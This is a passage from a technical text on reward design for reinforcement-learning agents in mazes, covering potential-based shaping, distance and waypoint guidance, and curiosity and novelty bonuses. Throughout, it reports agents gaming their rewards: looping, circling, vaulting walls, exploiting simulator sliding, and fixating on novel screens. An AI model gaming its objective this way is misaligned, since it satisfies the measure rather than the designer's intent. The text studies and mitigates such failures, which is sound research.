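Even an ideal potential can fail to help if the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the true value of each state under the optimal policy as its potential. Every correct action then earns a reward of exactly 0 and every wrong one earns less, so the agent should only have to find the actions that earn 0. In a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Estimates that start too high make the agent try every action, perhaps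 several times, while estimates that start too low can make it keep repeating the first action it tried.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes the speed of learning without changing the ranking of policies. But the reward for the final step changes by the whole constant, so a large one can make every ending, including the exit, look very attractive or very bad to an agent in training.

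A partly trained agent may also behave worse with shaping than without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a correct potential based on straight-line distance in their lava world. It rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and was also 0 in the lava because falling in ends the episode. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, a run that ends in lava collects the same discounted total from shaping as one that reaches the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet learned to prefer it. When the agent could see an area of seven by seven squares, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava without shaping and 53.3% with it. In a simulator this only lengthens training, but a robot that learns in a real building could be damaged.

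Some of their correctly shaped agents also looped. In the wall world, when agents saw only five by five squares and the potential was based on the shortest path, three of ten never learned the task, although all ten learned it without shaping. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had a higher total undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than episodes that reached the goal (2.1), so a designer who monitored only that total would have mistaken the loops for progress.

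Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that some agents failed to learn because a negative potential gives a small positive reward for standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but two of ten new agents still never learned. The researchers do not know why.

Finally, shaping preserves any fault in the original reward. In the gliding maze with m = 1, G = 50, γ = 0.99 and the exit 20 steps away, circling has a return of 100 and leaving has a return of 59.5. If the designer adds shaping whose potential is minus the distance to the exit, both returns rise by 20, to 120 and 79.5, and circling is still the best policy. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it. The designer therefore has to correct the original reward, whatever potential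 the robot trains with.

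## Choosing a guidance signal for a maze

Potential-based shaping accepts any potential, but a poor one can guide the robot into a wall. The most obvious candidate is the distance to the goal. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, illustrate one way it can fail. Their figure shows a maze and the reward

r = −‖x − x_d‖²

where x is the agent's position and x_d is the goal. At every step the agent loses the square of its straight-line distance from the goal, so it does best by closing that distance quickly. In the figure, this leads the agent around the maze and not through it.

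This is a drawing, not an experiment, but the reasoning is sound. The formula has no terms for walls or corridors, so if the ground outside the maze is open and walking around is quicker, that is the best policy. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that a designer must specify how the agent should reach the outcome.

A fence around the maze would close that route, but the agent could still get stuck inside. Suppose the penalty at each step is the squared distance to the goal, with γ = 0.99. The agent is at a wall 2 metres from the goal, and the way round takes 40 steps, all about 5 metres from the goal. Standing still forever gives a penalty of 4 per step, or a discounted total of 400. The detour gives 25 per step, or a discounted total of about 830, so the best policy is to stay at the wall. If the designer uses the plain distance instead of its square, the total is 200 for standing still and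 about 165 for the detour, so taking the detour is better.

Turning the distance into a potential would restore the right best policy in both cases, but the guidance would still point at the wall.

### Where straight-line distance points the wrong way

In one example, a hairpin maze has two parallel corridors, 5 metres long and 1 metre apart, joined at the far end. The robot starts at the near end of one corridor, and the exit is at the near end of the other. The designer has put waypoints, which the robot should pass in order, at the two far corners and the exit.

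| Robot's position | Straight-line distance to exit | Walking distance to exit | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 m | 11.0 m | 0 |
| Halfway up the first corridor | 2.7 m | 8.5 m | 0 |
| First far corner | 5.1 m | 6.0 m | 1 |
| Second far corner | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 2 |
| Halfway down the second corridor | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 |
| Exit | 0 m | 0 m | 3 |

The straight-line distance to the exit increases fivefold before it starts to fall, so a reward based on it penalises the agent throughout the first corridor. Its advantage is that the designer needs only the positions of the agent and the exit, not a map. The designer has to know where the walls are to calculate the walking distance, and has to know one correct route to place waypoints.

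In *Directed curiosity-driven exploration in hard exploration, sparse reward environments*, Jeewa, Pillay and Jembere (2019) tested straight-line guidance on a simulated ball that had to cross a platform to a target. On an open platform, the guided ball quickly learned the best route, even when the platform was so large that a ball rewarded only at the target never found it. The guided ball failed in all five runs with a single wall across the direct path, and in all five runs in a simple maze. In a second maze, where the best route ran close to the straight line, it found the target in two runs but did not settle on a reliable route in either. With a curiosity bonus added to the guidance, the ball learned the best route in all five runs with the single wall and in three of five runs in each maze.

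Their reward also has a small flaw that lets an agent gain by stepping back and forth. If R is the distance to the target as a fraction of the maximum and C is a scaling factor, a step closer earns C(1 − R) and any other step loses CR. This is not a difference of potentials, although Jeewa and colleagues call it policy invariant, meaning that it leaves the best policy unchanged. At R = 0.2, a step forward earns about 0.8C and a step back loses about 0.2C, so each pair of steps gains about 0.6C. The flaw did no harm on the platform with the single wall, where C was 0.001, because the 0.0006 gained was much less than the 0.02 time penalty for two steps.

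An agent can acquire the same bias even if nobody writes a distance reward. The contrastive method described earlier usually compares the outputs of its two networks by straight-line distance. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid trained this way in a U-shaped maze. It ran at the inner wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal area and fell, which ended the episode.

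Wang and colleagues had presented a similar vault as a new capability, but Klein and colleagues consider it undesirable because the humanoid reaches the goal without learning to walk there and stay. When Klein and colleagues switched the comparison to hyperbolic space, where long distances behave like distances along the branches of a tree, the humanoid walked round the corner. With a 64-layer network, it spent 240 steps at the goal, compared with around 100 with Wang and colleagues' 1,024-layer network. Goals behind the inner wall remained difficult in both geometries.

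An agent can also exploit the way a simulator handles collisions. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes navigation agents in the Habitat simulator, where an agent that hit an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. The agents used this to take paths that appeared to go through walls. The researchers fixed the problem by turning off sliding.

### Escaping dead ends without a map

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to keep using straight-line distance without the agent getting stuck in dead ends. They started with a reward given once, at the end of each run: 1 if the agent finished at the goal, and minus its distance from the goal otherwise. Under this rule, circling earns nothing and finishing at the goal scores highest. But training can still settle in a dead end, because any small change of route from there makes the run finish farther away.

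If the designer knew where the dead end was, they could name it as an "anti-goal" and score each run that misses the goal by

r′ = min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

where s is the finishing point, g the goal, ḡ the anti-goal and d the distance between two points. The run loses its distance from the goal but gets back its distance from the dead end. Designers rarely know the dead ends in advance, so Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates them from pairs of runs:

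1. The agent runs twice with the same policy, from the same start towards the same goal.
2. The program scores each run with the other run's finishing point as the anti-goal.
3. The program always learns from the run that finished farther from the goal. It learns from the closer run only if that run reached the goal, or if the two runs finished within a chosen distance ε of each other.

Suppose both runs finish in the same dead end, 3 metres from the goal. Each scores −3. If one instead finishes 6 metres from the goal and 7 metres from the other run, it scores min(0, −6 + 7) = 0. Training therefore favours leaving the dead end, even though that run finished farther from the goal. When one run reaches the goal, the goal becomes the other run's anti-goal. The two distances then cancel and a miss scores about 0, so the reward turns into the ordinary sparse reward as the agent improves.

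Trott and colleagues tested this in a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent received its own coordinates and the goal's but not the locations of the walls. They also tested it with a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the agent found the goal.

| Method | Ten-by-ten maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward at the end of the run | 0 | 0 |
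| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 1 | 3, without reaching a high success rate |
| Sparse reward with a curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |

With the plain distance reward, the agent in the ten-by-ten maze always ended up in the same corridor at the top. Sibling Rivalry avoided this only when ε was suitable. If ε was too small, the program discarded too many of the closer runs and the agent progressed slowly. If ε was too large, the agent ended up in the top corridor again.

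A good value of ε also became harder to find as the straight-line distance became more misleading. In a straight corridor, every value that Trott and colleagues tested worked. In their longest U-shaped maze, where nearly every point was farther from the goal than the dead end was, success depended on choosing ε carefully. A designer without a map therefore has to find ε by trial and error.

Using distance as the guidance signal can also trap an agent in tasks without walls. In another task, the agent moved around a grid and switched pixels on and off to copy a picture. Early in training, most of its random switches made the grid less like the picture, so it learned never to switch anything. An agent that had to copy structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks.

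### Measuring distance along the corridors

With a map, a program can calculate walking distances to the exit by breadth-first search. It labels the exit 0, every square one step away 1, and their unlabelled neighbours 2, and continues until it has covered the maze. From every labelled square except the exit, some move leads to a lower label, so an agent can always reach the exit by following lower labels. If the maze has one-way doors, the program has to spread the labels backwards through them, because the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A.

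Only the training program needs the map. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a drone using a precomputed map of shortest-path distances, but the drone flew with only a depth camera and no map. Its reward at each step was the reduction in its shortest-path distance, with caps on both gains and losses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that at 9 metres per second, the drone succeeded in 43.75% of flights when trained with this signal and in none when trained with straight-line distance.

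Gains and losses cancel around a loop only if the cap exceeds the distance the drone can cover in one step, which is 9 centimetres at that speed. With a lower cap, the drone could earn the full reward by approaching slowly, then lose less than that by retreating quickly.

A designer can also use the walking distance only once, at the end of a run. In a maze task in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent produces a whole list of moves and a program replays them. A run that touches a wall scores 0. Otherwise it earns up to half a point for finishing closer to the exit than it started and, if it gets out, up to another half point for a short route. Suppose the shortest route is 20 steps. A run that stops one step short of the exit scores 0.475, an escape in 40 steps scores 0.75 and an escape in 20 scores 1. An agent that gets out without touching a wall scores more than 0.5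 however long its route, so it always beats one that stays inside.

### Does the map help an agent that sees only part of the maze?

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two distances in their wall and lava worlds, where the barrier has a single opening. They turned each distance into a negative potential and used the exact shaping formula, so the best policy was practically the same in every case. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells, and the layout changed every episode. They trained ten agents for each row of the table, for 3 million steps each.

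| World and view | Guidance | Average success during training | Success after training | Agents that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | none | 56% | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Lava, 7×7 | straight-line | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Lava, 7×7 | walking | 84% | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5×5 | none | 44% | 71% | 2 | 18.7% |
| Lava, 5×5 | straight-line | 45% | 71% | 1 | 58.2% |
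| Lava, 5×5 | walking | 79% | 89% | 0 | 43.0% |
| Wall, 7×7 | none | 89% | 100% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | straight-line | 90% | 97% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | walking | 88% | 98% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | none | 94% | 96% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | straight-line | 82% | 93% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | walking | 65% | 68% | 3 | – |

In the lava world, agents guided by walking distance learned faster than the others with both views, although the difference from unguided agents at seven by seven was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Straight-line guidance had no detectable effect on learning there.

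The unguided agents' failures suggest why. After about the first 100,000 steps, they seldom died and mostly ran out of time. In tests at the end of training with the wider view, 88% of timed-out episodes ended before the agent crossed the line of lava. These agents could not find the opening, and walking distance leads directly to it. With the wider view, 23.1% of episodes timed out before the crossing under straight-line guidance, compared with 6.1% under walking distance.

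In the wall world, agents already learned well without guidance, so it had little room to help. With the narrow view, it even seemed to do harm. Straight-line guidance slowed learning by a small but statistically clear amount. Walking-distance guidance did more harm on average, but mostly because three agents got stuck in loops, and with only ten agents the difference could be due to chance. A designer should therefore train a few agents without guidance first, to see whether they need it.

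Khabibullaev and Dandekar also asked whether guidance helps more when the agent sees less. They compared how many steps agents took from the barrier to the goal and found no detectable difference between the views. The test was weak because that stretch was only 6 to 14 steps long and the estimates were imprecise.

Both kinds of guidance increased deaths in the first 500,000 steps because shaping rewards the step into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage that step by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.118 on squares next to the lava. This did not help, as 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava and learning was no faster. Stepping into lava from a square with potential Φ earns −Φ, so lowering Φ by 0.118 raises the reward for that step by 0.118 instead of penalising it. The opening is also in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential discourages the agent from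 taking the only way through.

Walking distance can mislead in other ways too. If someone moves a wall after the program has made the map, the labels may lead the robot to a gap that no longer exists. Shortest paths also cut close to corners, which suits a drone that needs to arrive quickly better than a robot that should not scrape the walls. To steer paths away from walls, the designer can count squares next to a wall as longer when calculating the distances.

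### A small walking robot and ten waypoints

Waypoints split the route into short stretches, and if each stretch is clear of walls, straight-line distance to the next waypoint is a good guide. The designer can measure progress by drawing a path through the waypoints and finding how far along it the nearest point to the robot lies. Where the path doubles back, as in the hairpin, the nearest point can jump from one corridor to the other. *Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2022), which rewards a drone for progress along a guiding path, warns that such sudden negative progress can stop the drone from learning to pass every waypoint. The paper adds a bonus for each waypoint, which is larger the closer the drone passes to the waypoint's centre.

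Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, used waypoints for MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall. Their simulated maze measures 2 by 1.2 metres, with corridors about 40 centimetres wide. Three inner walls with gaps at alternating ends force the robot along an S-shaped route. One trained policy handles the walking. Another, the navigator, receives the distances to the walls in eight directions, plus the direction and straight-line distance to the exit. It chooses a forward speed between −0.1 and 0.3 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 1.5 radians per second.

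They report that a reward for straight-line distance makes the robot walk towards the exit and press against the nearest wall. They therefore placed ten waypoints along the known route and defined progress p as the share of waypoints reached, plus a fraction for closeness to the next one. The navigator's reward has five terms:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | 50 times the change in p |
| Reaching the exit | 100 |
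| Moving forward faster than 0.05 m/s | 0.02 per step |
| Touching a wall | −0.5 |
| Turning | −0.005 times the turning rate, per step |

A step lasts 0.05 seconds, an episode ends after 600 steps, and γ is 0.99. Singh and Makhabel trained the navigator in a flat simulation where the robot is a disc with a radius of 5 centimetres. The navigator solved the maze in all of the last 100 evaluation episodes, in about 350 steps on average, and touched a wall in fewer than 5% of steps.

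Singh and Makhabel then combined the trained navigator with the walking policy in a full physical simulation and report that it solved the maze in all seven runs. It is less clear how long these runs took. They give the trained navigator's mean time as 43.3 seconds, but their results table lists those times under a hand-coded navigator, which also solved the maze in all seven runs. One of the listed runs took 12.2 seconds, although they estimate that the shortest route takes about 16. They report no success rate for training without waypoints and no runs on the physical robot, so the result shows that this reward can work in simulation, but not how much the waypoints contributed.

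### Checking the robot's reward for circling

The reward for moving forward resembles the glide reward, so it is worth checking in the same way. Singh and Makhabel do not publish such a check, but their weights and limits are enough to do one by hand. The calculations that follow are not theirs.

At 0.06 metres per second and the maximum turning rate, the robot follows a circle with a radius of 0.06/1.5 = 0.04 metres, or 4 centimetres. With its own 5-centimetre radius added, it needs a space 18 centimetres across, which fits easily in a 40-centimetre corridor. Each step earns 0.02 for movement and loses 0.0075 for turning, a net gain of 0.0125. The robot can therefore earn a positive reward by circling, though it may be able to earn more by leaving.

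| Source of reward | Total, no discount | Value at the start, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 600 steps | 7.5 | about 1.25 |
| Exit bonus after 350 steps | 100 | about 3 |
| Waypoint progress, spread evenly over 350 steps | 50 | about 14 |

Leaving the maze earns clearly more reward than circling. A wider circle would earn slightly more than the tight one, but the movement reward can never exceed 0.02 per step, or 2 in total after discounting. The progress term adds almost nothing to the reward for circling, because the robot loses on one half of each lap what it gains on the other.

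The progress term does the most to keep the robot on course from the start, even though the exit bonus has a larger weight. The bonus is 100, but discounting over 350 steps leaves only 3% of it. It becomes worth more than the remaining progress reward only in the last 200 steps or so. In a maze that took 1,000 steps, the bonus would be worth about 0.004 at the start and the waypoint progress about 5.

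The waypoints also need checking, because the robot might be able to collect one through a wall. It collects a waypoint by coming within 15 centimetres of it, and the inner walls are only 2.5 centimetres thick. The waypoints nearest to a wall are 10 centimetres from its midline. On the other side, the wall and the robot's body keep the robot's centre at least 6.25 centimetres from that midline, so the robot can get no closer than 16.25 centimetres to the waypoint. The 15-centimetre radius is therefore safe by 1.25 centimetres, but a radius larger than 16.25 centimetres would let the robot collect waypoints from the wrong corridor.

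The penalty for touching walls is weaker than it looks. Close to the exit, arriving one step sooner is worth about 1, twice the penalty for one contact, so the robot gains by taking a shortcut that brushes a wall once but saves a step. Singh and Makhabel kept the penalty moderate because they found that a strong one makes the robot avoid walls so much that it never learns to go through the gaps. If avoiding contact matters as much as reaching the exit, the designer could raise the penalty once the robot knows the route.

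Waypoints require the designer to know the solution already, and adjusting the weights cannot change that. Singh and Makhabel solved the maze before training, and the navigator learned to steer along their route. If someone moved a gap to the other end of its wall, the old waypoints would draw the robot towards a solid wall, and the designer would have to place new ones. A program with a map can find the new route and place the waypoints automatically, but if nobody has mapped the building, the designer can provide neither walking distances nor waypoints.

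## Rewarding curiosity and novelty

A designer without a map of the maze can still reward the agent for going somewhere new. The program computes this intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience, such as how often it has visited a square or how badly it predicted what it would see there. The program then adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic reward, which is the reward for the task.

### Boredom in a playroom

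Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person or an animal does it for its own sake. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to an agent in a simulated playroom. The room held a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Any change in light or sound counted as an interesting event, and earned the agent

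r = τ(1 − P)

where τ is a constant and P is the probability that the agent's learned model had given to the event. The first time the light comes on, P is near 0 and the reward is near τ. With practice P approaches 1 and the reward disappears. Chentanez and colleagues describe the agent as getting "bored" at that point and moving on.

The agent learned the easy events first. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. Making this happen takes 14 steps because the agent needs the light on to find the music block and must then turn it off again. When only the monkey's cry earned an extrinsic reward, an agent with the intrinsic reward learned the task much sooner than one without it. The agent with the intrinsic reward also stored each event it had mastered as a reusable skill, so the comparison doesn't show how much the intrinsic reward contributed by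 itself.

### Why a limited agent can do better on a different reward

It seems natural to give an agent the designer's own goal as its reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in a later paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is often a mistake. They let a designer score an agent's whole lifetime h by a number F(h), such as the amount of food it eats, and define the optimal reward function as

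r* = argmax E[F(h)]

The maximum is over all the reward functions the agent could use, and h is the lifetime that results when the agent learns from one of them. One of these functions copies F, so the best function can't do worse than that copy. It can do better if the agent has too little time, memory or computing power to find the best policy.

One experiment tested this with a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and after the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans ahead with a learned model, but the model treats the current view as the whole situation, so it doesn't account for where the bird has just looked.

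Singh and colleagues compared a reward for eating with a mixture of that reward and a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. The bonus is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 for an action last taken ten steps ago.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
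| 0.147 for eating, plus 0.989 times the recency bonus | 408.7 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, but the next worm always appeared somewhere else. The recency bonus made it search the corridors in turn.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm and instead limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The bonus made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Between these extremes, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, a bird that kept track of the places it had already checked ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird with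 the recency bonus. If a designer can give the robot a better memory, that may therefore help more than a bonus.

Finding the best reward function takes a lot of computation. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 candidates in simulation for an agent in a grid of only six by six squares. Designers usually pick one of a few standard bonuses instead.

### Counting visits

The simplest standard bonus gives the agent

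β/√N

for its Nth visit to a state, where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half of that and the hundredth a tenth.

Suppose the designer of the gliding maze replaces the glide reward with this bonus, so that a clean step earns 1/√N instead of 1. The other numbers stay the same: γ = 0.99, an exit bonus of 50, a loop of 40 squares, and an exit 20 unvisited squares away, which makes leaving worth 59.5. Each step on lap k earns 1/√k, so completing that lap before leaving earns (1 − γ⁴⁰) × 100/√k. The delay reduces the value of leaving by (1 − γ⁴⁰) × 59.5. The lap is therefore worthwhile only if 100/√k is above 59.5.

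| Lap k | Bonus per step | 100/√k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The best policy is to make two laps and then leave. With the original glide reward, the last column would stay at 100 and the robot would never leave.

If the visit counts carry over from one episode to the next, the squares on the way out also lose their novelty bonus, but the exit keeps its bonus. From the fourth visit to each square onward, a step earns at most 0.5, and the exit bonus needed to end circling falls from 99 to 49.5. The bonus of 50 is then enough even if the agent has already visited every square on the way. If the program resets the counts at the start of each episode, the agent repeats the two laps every time.

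Adding the count bonus to the glide reward does not have this effect. The bonus draws the robot into new corridors, which makes it more likely to find the exit. But a clean step still earns 1 after the bonus fades, so the threshold returns to 99 and circling is again the best policy.

### Measuring novelty without counting

A robot with a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. If each image counts as a separate state, the visit count N is almost always 1 and the bonus rarely shrinks. One remedy is to count similar images as the same state. Two others replace the count with the error of a neural network.

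Pathak and colleagues introduced the intrinsic curiosity module in 2017. One network reduces each observation s to a short list of numbers, φ(s). A second predicts the list for the next observation from the current list and the action. The bonus is proportional to the squared prediction error:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the actual list, and η sets the size of the bonus. To keep irrelevant detail out of the lists, the program trains them so that another network can infer the agent's action from two successive lists. Including a door that the robot pushes open helps with this, but the training gives no reason to include a flickering lamp, because the flicker is no clue to the action.

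Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, does not try to predict the future. One network, f, has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of f on the observations the agent receives, and the bonus is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is small in a familiar corridor, where f̂ has been trained on many similar images, and usually large in a new room. It therefore works like a rough visit count that also covers images the agent has never seen in exactly that form.

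Empowerment rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow, which measures how much a later state reveals about the action that led to it. In a maze where moves always work and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, one-step empowerment is log₂ of the number of squares the agent could occupy after its next action. A dead end has two such squares and scores 1 bit, a straight corridor scores 1.58 bits, and a T-junction scores 2 bits. These scores do not fall with repeated visits, so an agent rewarded for empowerment alone could push against the wall of a T-junction forever and earn 2 bits at each step.

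### Selecting for new behaviour

Novelty can also replace the goal completely during training. Dharna and colleagues summarise novelty search as rewarding an AI for doing something it has never done before. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published the best-known test of the method in 2011, using a simulated wheeled robot in mazes with misleading dead ends. An evolutionary algorithm bred neural networks to steer the robot. In one set of runs, the algorithm favoured robots that finished close to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the other, it favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished, including both current robots and a stored selection of earlier ones.

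In the harder maze, selection for closeness to the exit produced a robot that reached it in 3 of 40 runs, while selection for novelty did so in 39 of 40. As in the earlier mazes, the straight-line score favoured dead ends near the exit. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once enough robots have finished there. The closed maze also helped because it limited where robots could finish. In an open field, robots could keep finishing somewhere new without getting near the goal.

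The method can also produce behaviour that nobody expected. Dharna and colleagues report an experiment by Batra and colleagues, who used an algorithm based on novelty search to find different ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. The algorithm looked for gaits covering every possible share of time that each foot could spend on the ground. Batra and colleagues assumed that a share of zero was impossible, but they had removed the rule that ended an episode when the humanoid fell. It learned to drop to the floor and push itself along with its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

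### The television and the flowers

A bonus for prediction error works as intended only if the agent can learn to predict whatever it keeps looking at. The agent can't do this with a television that shows one of ten pictures at random. Even a perfect model can give each picture a probability of only 0.1, so under the playroom formula the agent earns 0.9τ every time the picture changes, however long it watches. The corridors become predictable, and the agent stops earning a bonus there.

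In 2018, Burda and colleagues put such a screen into a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents with a prediction-error bonus learned to reach the goal much more slowly than in the same maze without the screen, though some still reached it after long training. The agent's control over the channel matters for the curiosity module because a new picture shows that the agent has just pressed the button, which makes the screen useful to include in the lists of numbers.

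Random network distillation works better with ten pictures, because the second network can learn all ten outputs even if their order is random. But it has other weaknesses. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents trained with this bonus in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed close to deadly hazards, which Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls", because these moments are rare and so stay novel.

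Ordinary features of an environment can have the same effect as the television. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. His program stored shrunken copies of the game's screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match in the store. At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. Once outdoors, however, it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and moving characters, whose combinations kept producing screens that the program counted as new. By Whidden's account, the agent gained more reward from "watching the flowers and waves" than from setting out on a journey.

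A few animations are enough to cause this. Five objects that each cycle independently through four images can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens while the agent stands still.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. This fix works only if animations change the screen less than a new place does. Otherwise, a threshold high enough to exclude the flowers would also exclude new towns. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have had this problem. They add that it might then find another source of endless novelty at that level of description.

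### When watching is worth more than leaving

If a screen earns a bonus of b at every step and never becomes familiar, watching it forever is worth b/(1 − γ). The web article *Goal Hijacking* takes b as the largest bonus available at any step and uses this formula as an upper limit on the total value of bonuses. It notes that a large enough goal reward would always exceed the limit, but that in practice plentiful bonuses can easily outweigh a single distant reward.

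Suppose the robot is at the screen, the exit is n steps away, and the squares in between no longer earn a bonus. Leaving is worth γ^(n−1)G, so watching is better when

b > (1 − γ)γ^(n−1) G

With an exit bonus of 1, the smallest bonus that keeps the robot at the screen is as follows.

| Steps to the exit | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0083 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
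| 500 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

Distance to the exit did not affect the threshold for the glide reward, because the robot kept earning that reward on its way out. With the screen, it earns nothing on the way, so a weaker screen is enough to keep it from leaving when the exit is farther away. Raising γ makes the problem worse near the exit but better far from it.

A bonus that shrinks with repeated visits can still delay an agent. Forbes and colleagues analyse a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of visits to a square in the current episode, in a task with a reward of 1 at the goal. An agent beside the goal that waits for one step loses 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, and gains α/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.02, the loss is 0.005 and the gain is 0.01 after one visit, 0.0067 after two and 0.005 after three, so the agent does best to wait for two steps. More training does not remove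 the delay because the counts restart in every episode. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the agent does best not to wait, since it would lose 0.01 and gain at most 0.0025.

The designer can shrink the bonus until such delays no longer increase the robot's total reward, but a very small bonus may not be enough to get the robot to the exit.

### Five grid worlds

Studies of novelty bonuses often use games that agents can't learn without a bonus, so there is no ordinary behaviour to compare with. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose small grid worlds that an agent can mostly learn from the goal reward alone. They trained agents with no bonus, with a count bonus of 1/√N, with the curiosity module, and with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. They ran each combination of world and bonus ten times and tuned the size of each bonus by hand.

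In the smaller of two DoorKey worlds, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Without a bonus, it failed to learn this in two of ten runs. Agents with a bonus reached the top reward earlier. Those with the count bonus got there first, followed by those with the curiosity module, but agents with the entropy bonus also failed in two runs. In a 16-by-16 version, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, and only in four of ten runs.

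Results were similar in a room where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Without a bonus, the agent failed in two runs, while with the count or curiosity bonus it succeeded in all ten. With the entropy bonus, it learned a poor policy in which it went to the red door and then seemed to ignore the blue one.

In FourRooms, the agent starts at a random place in one of four connected rooms and has to find a goal that is also placed at random. All three bonuses lowered the average reward, although the task seems to call for exploration. The agents with a bonus covered no more of the map than the agent without one. They spent much of their time searching inside rooms, while the agent without a bonus learned to move from room to room. In the fifth world, an empty room with the goal always in the same corner, the count and entropy bonuses sped up learning slightly, but the curiosity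 module did not.

So a bonus helped most when the agent had to complete a sequence of steps before earning any reward. It could distract an agent that already found the goal often enough to learn. As with distance-based guidance, a few trial runs without the bonus will show which case applies.

### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based shaping protects the best policy because the shaping rewards add up to the same total on every path. Novelty bonuses lack this property because they depend on everything the agent has done so far. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way to convert them. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts them all. The program first divides each bonus from k steps earlier by γ^k, so that the discounted total is zero. Watching the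 television then adds nothing to the agent's total reward, but the early bonuses still lead the agent to new places while it learns.

The method works only if each bonus is independent of the agent's later actions. This is true of counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation, but not of most forms of empowerment.

Because of the large subtraction at the end, an agent in training may also learn that endings are bad, including the one at the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from every step, which keeps the expected final correction near zero. In a small world where the agent must walk along a cliff, agents with random network distillation or the simple conversion never reached the goal, while those with the averaged version earned as much as agents with no bonus. In a longer version of the cliff, which was hard to learn without help, the averaged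 version did better than no bonus, but no agent learned a reliable policy.

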